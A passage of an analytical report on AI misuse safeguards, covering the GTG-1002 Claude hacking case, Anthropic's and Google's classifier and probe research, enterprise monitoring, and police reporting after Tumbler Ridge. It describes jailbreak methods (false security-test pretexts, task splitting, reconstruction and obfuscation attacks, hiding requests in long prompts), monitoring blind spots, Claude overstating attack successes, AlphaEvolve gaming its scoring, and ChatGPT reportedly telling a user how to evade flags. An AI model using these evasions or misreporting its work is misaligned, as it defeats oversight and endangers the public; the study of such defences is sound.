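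Other critics doubted that the models could do what Anthropic described. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises the view that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human help and were not much better at automating attacks than older hacking tools. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can".

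Some evidence already counted against these doubts. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar system that used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a hacker with links to China had used the hacking-competition story mentioned earlier to get the kind of help Gemini had first refused. A false story about security testing could therefore work on more than one company's model. The general doubt about agents also became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with no attacker directing them. Those were newer models, though, so their success doesn't confirm what Claude did in September 2025.

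Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Anthropic's estimate of four to six human decisions partly answers the second question, but its report gives no error rate. Without one, it's hard to judge how much the attackers gained. If nine in ten of Claude's reported discoveries were wrong, for example, the operators would have spent much of their time checking them.

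### A company's account of its own product

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the attack to advertise its technology. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called the report "marketing guff" in a post quoted by BleepingComputer. Anthropic did stand to gain from describing a powerful attack by Claude. Its announcement ended by arguing that the same abilities made Claude "crucial for cyber defense" and advising security teams to try AI in their own work.

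But Anthropic also reported facts that were bad for its business. Foreign spies had misled its model, its safeguards had failed to stop them at first, and the spies had used its customers' favourite coding tool to help break into companies that might also be customers. A purely promotional report would probably have left out the passwords that Claude invented. The commercial motive justifies caution about broad claims such as "first documented case", but it is weak evidence that Anthropic made up the whole campaign.

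Companies can also have an interest in playing down misuse. OpenAI's October report estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. The estimate may be right, but it favors OpenAI, and outsiders can't check it against ChatGPT's records. They can't check Anthropic's 80–90% figure either.

Such a report is more trustworthy on some claims than on others. A developer has the best evidence of what users asked and how the model answered, since it can read the records. For GTG-1002, these records can show that software was sending Claude requests faster than a person could type, but they alone can't show that Claude's decisions were good, because an ordinary program can also send requests quickly. Readers had to rely on Anthropic even for the speed. The company first reported "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this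 a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

The records are less reliable evidence of what happened to the victims. Claude sometimes claimed successes that hadn't occurred, so a recorded claim that it had stolen a password proves little. Confirmation has to come from the victim's systems or stolen data that investigators recognise as genuine. Anthropic said it had validated the handful of intrusions but didn't explain how or name the victims. This is understandable, since victims may not want publicity, but it leaves the most serious claim without public evidence.

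Attribution is harder still. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets fit the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose. The working hours are weak evidence, because many people keep them and a careful attacker could imitate them. The overlap with known groups would be much stronger evidence, but only people with access to the indicators could examine it.

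Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would choose an American model whose developer was likely to notice them. She suggested that they might have wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. The group's efforts to avoid detection are some evidence against this guess. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

OpenAI's case with the reused email address is easier to verify than anything Anthropic published about GTG-1002. Proofpoint and Volexity had already described the hackers from the victims' side, so readers can compare accounts from companies with different evidence and products. Google's account of PROMPTSTEAL is also easier to verify because Ukrainian investigators had found the malware too.

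No developer can tell from its own cases how common such attacks are elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002 "likely reflects consistent patterns" across advanced models, while acknowledging that it could only see how Claude was used. The prediction was reasonable, but a single case was not enough to confirm it.

### From one company's report to Congress

Anthropic's claims soon influenced people who could not check them, and some repeated them inaccurately. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had used Claude to "breach" at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had counted about 30 targets and only a few successes. On 26 November, three Republican committee and subcommittee chairmen in the House of Representatives asked Anthropic, Google and the security company Quantum Xchange to testify. The House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic,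 Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous", which is fair.

At the hearing on 17 December, Josh Brecheen, one of those chairmen, said that complex attacks could now proceed with "little to no human interaction". Graham repeated under oath Anthropic's estimate that the group had automated 80–90% of the work. The oath gave Anthropic a stronger reason to be accurate, but the estimate still came from the same company and records.

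Anthropic's later reports gave outsiders more to compare. Its September 2026 report covers dozens of numbered groups instead of a single campaign, and readers could compare its attribution of GTG-20006 with public reporting.

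## 2026: cheaper classifiers and monitoring across many requests

GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusal training partly by giving it one small task at a time. A classifier that reads each message alone can be evaded the same way. In 2026, Anthropic and Google found ways to screen long conversations with less compute, and Anthropic began to look for patterns across many requests from business customers. Looking for these patterns required storing data that some of Anthropic's largest customers did not want it to hold.

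### Judging the answer together with the question

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers judged requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues, the Anthropic team behind *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two kinds of attack that exploited this:

- In a *reconstruction attack*, the user scatters a forbidden question through harmless text. For example, each function in a computer program returns one word of the question, and the user asks Claude to join the words and answer.
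- In an *obfuscation attack*, the user gets Claude to disguise its answer. The paper's example asks how to capture "winter's breath", a riddle about hydrochloric acid. The answer alone reads like a fairy tale, but the clues in the question give it away.

These tricks also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

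Their solution was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and then checks the answer in light of the request as Claude writes it. To test it, Anthropic again paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, this time with eight questions about CBRN weapons. The team counted a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found such jailbreaks about half as often as with the older design. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well.

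To reduce compute, the team used a cascade of two models. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the larger model uses one unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33 units and the second stage adds an average of 0.1. The total is 0.43 units instead of one, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

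### Probes as the first stage

A probe can be that cheap because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the activations at one token, *w* is the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion calculations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

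The training is less simple. Suppose two conversations begin with the same question about a medicine, and one of them later turns to making a weapon. The training data labels one whole conversation harmful and the other harmless, so a probe trained in the ordinary way would learn to give the shared opening a score of about 0.5. The team dealt with this in two steps:

1. It averaged the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word couldn't set off an alarm.
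2. It gave most weight in training to the places where the probe saw the strongest signs of harm. The weight of each place is proportional to e^(*z*/τ), where *z* is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last place gets about 99% of the weight.

The probe therefore learns mainly from the weapon passage in the harmful conversation, and the weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm in the harmless one.

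On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two also tended to make different mistakes, which makes them suitable for combining in a cascade.

In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow deployment", a trial that records what a system would do. It would have refused 0.05% of requests.

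| System | Computing power (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

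The saving in computing power is the strongest result. If the older design added about 24% to the computation needed to run Claude, as the 2025 paper reported for its classifiers, the final system adds less than 1%.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker because the numbers are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. Participants found one, which could partly be luck. The evidence is better for the cascade without a probe, where participants found five vulnerabilities compared with about 11 expected at the older rate, though Anthropic had changed the questions and the rewards by then. No participant found a jailbreak for either cascade that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated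 tools and a lot of effort, so a reward programme doesn't show what the best attackers can do.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from something other than the new architecture, such as better training data or different thresholds. At 0.05%, the system would still refuse 50,000 requests in every 100 million.

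### What stricter settings cost

An average over all traffic is a poor measure for scientists, who ask far more questions that resemble dangerous ones. This became obvious when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable was based on Mythos, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic had decided in April not to release it to the general public.

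Anthropic extended Fable's classifiers to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and illicit distillation. It also began having an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests and telling users about the switch, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. When a classifier flags a harmless request, the user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer, which is usually better than a refusal.

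The classifiers can still flag many harmless questions. When a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?", the weaker model answered, though Anthropic soon fixed that case. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on difficult science questions fell from about 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures, which suggests that the classifiers stopped Fable from answering roughly two in five of the questions. Efficient classifiers make such screening affordable, but a developer still has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

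### A short request in a million tokens

Cybersecurity is particularly difficult for classifiers because an attacker and a defender may ask almost the same thing. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested probes on this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes check only what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not its answers.

The researchers found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Users can give Gemini entire codebases, up to about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a request inside one. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average, so a harmful request of 50 tokens among 900,000 tokens of harmless code makes up only one part in 18,000 of that average.

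Training on long prompts helps, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted into the chips' memory. The team therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones:

- An *attention probe* learns which tokens deserve more weight in the average. A huge amount of harmless text can still dilute the signal.
- A *MultiMax* probe uses only the highest-scoring tokens, so harmless text can't dilute them. But among a million tokens, a harmless one may well score high by chance.
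- A *rolling* probe calculates a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens, then takes the highest. One odd token has limited influence, and text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't matter.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and found solutions similar to MultiMax.

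The table shows results for several designs. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
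| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, with MultiMax scoring in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Rolling probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The rolling probe and AlphaEvolve's design largely solved the problem of length at a small fraction of the cost of Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to one caption in the paper, the probes performed better than language models, but Flash had the lowest weighted error in these results. The differences among the best methods are small compared with their error bars, so it is safer to call those methods comparable.

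A classifier with a low weighted error can still miss many attacks of particular kinds. The rolling probe missed 26% of conversations that started innocently and became malicious over several turns. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

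Their cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's in that it has two thresholds. It passes prompts that the probe scores below the low threshold, flags those above the high one, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to Flash. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though again with wide error bars. The researchers estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt.

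Google has used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues call this deployment successful, but the results they report come from test sets. Some of the training and test prompts came from real users, with personal information removed, and the team tested the probes on traffic from a different Google product than the one used in training. The false alarm figures are therefore more realistic than the figures for multi-turn attacks, which were written with the help of models.

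When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreak prompts for the tests, early versions sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the servers. This was specification gaming, because the scoring counted a missing answer as a successful attack. The team then changed the scoring.

### Claude labels its own conversations

Anthropic's next method, *self-assessment*, has Claude judge a conversation right after answering, so it needs no separate classifier. Anthropic began using it in June 2026 and described it publicly in October. Business Today reports that it runs on a large share of Claude's traffic and on every model since Fable 5.

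The steps are as follows:

1. Claude answers the user as usual.
2. The system adds a hidden instruction that asks Claude to review the whole conversation, including the answer it has just given.
3. Claude writes a short label that the user doesn't see. It can state the reason for concern, the type of harm, the priority and whether Claude refused.
4. If the label indicates harm, the system flags the conversation for later review. It does not block anything, so Anthropic still relies on its other classifiers to stop an answer.

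The method needs little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to add the label. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in the Bangladeshi daily Prothom Alo, gives Anthropic's figures as about ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% more computing, and contrasts this with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. The comparison somewhat flatters the new method, since 24% matches the classifiers of 2025, and Anthropic had already found a way to remove most of that overhead by January 2026.

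On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. For high-priority conversations the figure was 94%, and Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, which also makes mistakes. If that classifier hypothetically found 80% of all harmful conversations, self-assessment would have found at least about 62%, and possibly more, because it may have flagged some that the classifier missed.

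Even a 1% false-positive rate would flag a million of every 100 million harmless conversations, so reviewers need the priority label to find the most serious cases first.

Self-assessment doesn't depend on a fixed list of forbidden subjects, so it may recognise kinds of harm that nobody planned for. Anthropic tested this by leaving certain examples of fraud and hacking out of the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of them. According to Prothom Alo, in August alone the system identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

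The weakness is that the model reviewing the conversation is the one the user has been trying to fool. If an attacker has convinced Claude that an intrusion is an authorised security test, as GTG-1002 did, Claude may repeat that mistake in its label. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss harmful activity, particularly when users try to get around its safeguards. An independent classifier or a probe would be less likely to make the same mistake, which is a good reason to keep both alongside Claude's own labels.

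These methods work only where the developer has switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that disabled both blocking and logging.

### The dispute over 30 days of data

Self-assessment covers a whole conversation, but an attacker can split an attack across several conversations or accounts. Detecting such an attack requires stored records, and until 2026 many business customers had contracts for zero data retention.

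On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for Fable and its other most capable models. It would instead keep prompts and answers for 30 days, without using them for training. Anthropic says the change affected organisations that had zero data retention, including those using Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It did not affect people with personal accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

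Anthropic's security argument for storing data is strong. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the example of a thief using a bank's stolen access key. Each request may look normal individually, and only a comparison with the bank's usual behaviour reveals the theft. The 30-day storage period is less well supported. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that had to be 30 days.

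The customers also had good reasons to object. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports, all under strict rules about who may see them. If Anthropic stored this material, these companies would have to tell their own customers, change contracts and satisfy their internal security rules. Many accepted that monitoring was useful but still found it difficult to use the models.

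In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes a report in which Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the policy. The report also described real risks to Anthropic's business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic adopted the policy anyway, even though most of its revenue came from businesses, and this is some of the better evidence that it valued the monitoring.

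Anthropic soon relaxed this policy. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic exempted its latest Opus model, and that OpenAI announced its own system with zero data retention in August. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. For the several weeks until it was ready, eligible business customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, even though Anthropic had called the stored data necessary for effective detection. Commercial pressure most likely explains the change, although PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic kept the June policy for subscribers outside the enterprise plans.

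### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic opened a public beta of the system on 23 November 2026. It still requires customers to keep 30 days of data for Mythos and Fable, but the data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage. The process works like this:

1. The customer sets up storage with Amazon or Google and controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the record of who has opened what.
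2. As people use Claude, the system writes encrypted records to that storage and deletes its temporary copies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) notes that the records may contain prompts, answers and the model's reasoning.
3. Automated software scans the records for patterns that extend across requests. It looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
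4. If it finds something, it creates a *Safety Case*. In engineering, this term usually means an argument that a system is safe, but here it is simply an alert. It states the type of harm and the status of the case and lists the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security staff review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes. Anthropic receives an alert and some technical information about the case, but its employees can't read the conversations.

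For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the software, and the data never leaves its systems. The customer holds the keys, but the software must decrypt the records to scan them, so the customer still has to trust whoever operates it. According to Exame, the customer's own staff can't open the protected records directly. Presumably they use the identification numbers to find the conversations in their own logs.

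The system addresses attacks that checking requests one at a time would miss. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

The same monitoring can flag an agent that goes beyond what its user wanted, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. That is misalignment, of which the Melbourne gym booking was a minor case. Because the monitor tracks actions over time, it can flag them whether a criminal or the model itself had the idea. Security staff still have to find out which, because they would lock out a criminal but correct or restrict a faulty agent.

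Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg that he expected the additional storage fees to be "immaterial". The larger expense is probably staff time, since customers now have to find people to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security observes.

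More than 100 companies helped design the system, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. This shows that Anthropic listened to its customers, but it isn't evidence that the monitoring works. Anthropic's September announcement included no figures on how many attacks the system catches or how many false alarms it produces.

The arrangement could miss an attack in several ways. Turow described occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data, while Anthropic's announcement refers to a "rolling window" of traffic without giving its length. If the window covered one day, for instance, an attacker who made one suspicious request every two days would never have two in it at once. The arrangement also doesn't automatically cover data from some other Claude features, including uploaded files and Claude Managed Agents sessions, though Anthropic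 may monitor those in other ways.

Leaving the review to the customer works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's key, since the customer wants to catch the thief and knows what its employees normally do, but it works badly if the customer, or someone on its security team, is responsible for the misuse. Anthropic would still see an alert, but without the conversations it would have much less evidence for a ban.

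Anthropic would also learn less from each case. Its report on GTG-1002 depended on records of what the attackers had asked and what Claude had done. If a similar group used an account stolen from a bank and protected by the new system, Anthropic's investigators would depend on what the bank chose to tell them. The system's terms also forbid Anthropic from using the conversations to train better classifiers.

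OpenAI has been working on a similar compromise called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Customers can store the data themselves or let OpenAI store it under keys that they control. OpenAI is also testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them, according to Metz. Its investigators could then read nothing from those customers and would depend entirely on automated signals and customers' own reports.

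## 2026: bans, identity checks and reports to the police

Large companies that use Claude can now review alerts about their own accounts. For personal accounts, the developer alone decides what an alert means and whether to tell anyone else. OpenAI made such a decision in June 2025 about the account of a teenager who killed eight people eight months later.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The system scans for misuse, including activity that may further violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI banned the account but told no one outside the company. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president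 of global policy, later explained that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* recounts a Mother Jones report that Van Rootselaar had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. If that is right, she had named a real target, and the element OpenAI found missing was probably a date or signs of preparation. British Columbia later claimed in court that OpenAI's reviewers had advised telling the police and that the company did not follow that advice (Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No court has tested this claim yet, but if it is true, detection and review both worked, and the failure lay with whoever overruled the reviewers.

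On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police had published her name. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return had missed her. Mother Jones also reported that, while she was using the second account, ChatGPT told her how to avoid another flag by presenting violent scenarios as fiction.

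### OpenAI's letter to Canada

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, and set out what the company had changed or would change:

- OpenAI had made its criteria for telling the police more flexible. A user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help to assess difficult cases.
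- It would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.
- It would improve its detection of banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous.
- It would periodically review how sensitive its automated systems are to signs of violence.
- ChatGPT would direct people in distress to helplines in their own area.

O'Leary added that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also wrote that the company had begun working on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, and might have reconsidered Van Rootselaar's in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review in the letter. It would have taken fairly little work, since the company would only have had to reread cases it already knew about,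 provided it had kept the conversations.

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in an open letter for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### A bill and more than 30 lawsuits

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots* (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis protocols for users who discuss self-harm, suicide or violence. A new regulator would enforce these duties. Marc Miller, the minister presenting the bill, said that OpenAI had made "an egregious human error".

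CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* quotes academics who thought the bill lacked detail and would be easy to get around. Officials expected passing the bill to take a year and setting up the regulator another 18 months, so the new rules were unlikely to take full effect before the end of 2028. An advocate quoted in Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* thought the bill's value would depend on how officials worked out the details. The hardest detail to settle is what a company must do once it has noticed a violent user.

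Victims' families, survivors and witnesses had already filed more than 30 separate suits by the time British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September, according to Point.md's *Autoritățile din Columbia Britanică au dat în judecată OpenAI*. The province sued in California, OpenAI's home state, accusing the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product. It wants money for medical costs and a new school, and an order that would force OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

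OpenAI asked the court to keep the chats secret, citing the continuing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American law that restricts the disclosure of stored communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments on 3 December. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the province opposed secrecy and that the police, who knew of OpenAI's request, took no position. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law covers ChatGPT. She let the parties black out one name and practical instructions for making weapons, and set publication of the rest for 8 December.

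The ruling covers only what the public may read. But Corley described ChatGPT's answers to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue in these cases" (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The lawsuits therefore concern the model's behaviour as well as OpenAI's failure to call the police. The chats should also help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's threshold for reporting users was too high or its staff misapplied a reasonable one.

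### When to call the police

The choice of threshold can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that a user will really attack someone, *q* the chance that a report to the police would prevent it, *B* the harm prevented, and *C* the harm that a report does to a harmless person. A report does more good than harm if

*p* · *q* · *B* > (1 − *p*) · *C*

Suppose that a mass shooting is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, and that a report has a 10% chance of preventing it. The company should then report a user whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low threshold is attractive, because even a small chance of preventing several deaths can outweigh many unnecessary police visits.

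Tumbler Ridge strengthens this case. A requirement that the danger be imminent excludes people who plan slowly, and Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban. The police may also know things the developer doesn't, such as earlier calls to the same address or guns in the house, that could turn a weak signal from a chat into a strong one. If the company bans a user without reporting them, it can lose sight of the user while nobody else learns of the danger, and the user can open another account or switch to a rival's model.

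One argument for a high threshold is that *C*, the harm done by an unnecessary report, may be large. Police who arrive expecting a gunman may hurt someone, especially a person in a mental health crisis. If an unnecessary report is on average one hundredth as bad as a shooting, instead of one ten-thousandth, the threshold in the example rises from 0.1% to about 9%. More reports may also make each one less likely to prevent a shooting, because officers who receive hundreds of useless tips will give each one less attention. Even a correct report may achieve little if the person has not yet committed a crime.

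The comparison leaves out another harm, to people who are never reported. Someone with violent thoughts may stop describing them to a chatbot that could have suggested a helpline. Novelists, victims of abuse and people who are merely furious may also censor themselves.

Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, makes the legal version of this argument. An earlier Canadian bill on online harms exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, except child abuse material. Its drafters added these protections after critics said a previous plan would encourage surveillance and quick reports to the police. Geist considers a chat with an AI much closer to a private message than to a public post, since normally only the user and the company see it. To find dangerous users, a company would have to analyse everyone's private conversations.

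Geist's argument is strongest against a law that would force companies to start monitoring. It is weaker against reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies already scan chats for other kinds of misuse. Once a reviewer has read a plan to attack a real place, most of the intrusion has happened, whether or not the company reports it.

OpenAI's 2025 requirement that a threat be "imminent" seems easier to give up than its requirement that the threat be "credible". Many people write violent things, but far fewer describe a particular target and a way of attacking it. Reporting credible plans without a date would therefore probably lead to few harmless people being reported to the police, while reporting threats that aren't credible would lead to many more. OpenAI's new criteria appear to relax both requirements somewhat, since a user may no longer have to mention the target or the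 means.

The lawsuits give companies a reason to lower their thresholds for reporting users to the police, whether or not lower thresholds are better. OpenAI faces claims over eight deaths because it did not alert the police, and Florida's attorney general sued it in June over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A harmless user who had an unpleasant visit from the police would have much less to sue for. An increase in reports could therefore be due to commercial and legal caution just as easily as to greater concern for safety.

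### A "diary" in Florida

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. She allegedly mentioned a new gun in a message the next day. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*, Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and a human reviewer judged the threat credible and informed the police. Officers detained the woman at her home without incident, and court records show a felony charge dated 30 September.

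The sheriff said the woman had admitted to using Claude as a diary, according to UNN's *Anthropic reported a user to the police over a chat with Claude*. She reportedly denied meaning to attack anyone (RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*). She could receive up to 15 years in prison, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, a commentary hostile to the company.

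The reviewer's decision was reasonable on the reported facts, because the woman had named a real target and a new gun would have given her the means to attack. But nobody knows whether the report prevented an attack, and perhaps nobody ever will. For the same reason, the cases in which companies inform the police will not provide clear evidence about when they should do so.

The charge falls under a Florida law that applies to threats sent or posted in a way that lets another person view them. The woman apparently didn't realise that anyone at Anthropic could read her chats. If a court decides that the reviewer counts as the other person, Anthropic's monitoring will have helped to turn a private note into a crime. A company can have good reasons to ask the police to check on someone without wanting her prosecuted for what she wrote, but it can't control what happens after it calls.

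Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* compares this with other recent cases:

| Case | What the user wrote | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida, ChatGPT, March | Talk of killing his ex-girlfriend | OpenAI told the FBI; he pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation |
| San Antonio, Claude, 11 August | Questions about a shooting at a nearby primary school | The FBI alerted the police, who arrested a 22-year-old man on a felony charge |
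| San Francisco, Claude, 14 August | A threat against Anthropic's chief executive, with a claim to have bought a rifle | Anthropic told the police; no arrest or charge |
| Florida, Claude, 26 September | A threat against a sheriff's office | Anthropic told the police; felony charge |

These are the cases that reached the press, so they show that companies do contact the police, but not how often they do it or how often they are wrong. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. That standard doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so as written it is looser than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025. Anthropic counted no emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025, but its published figures on government requests exclude reports that it makes on its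 own initiative.

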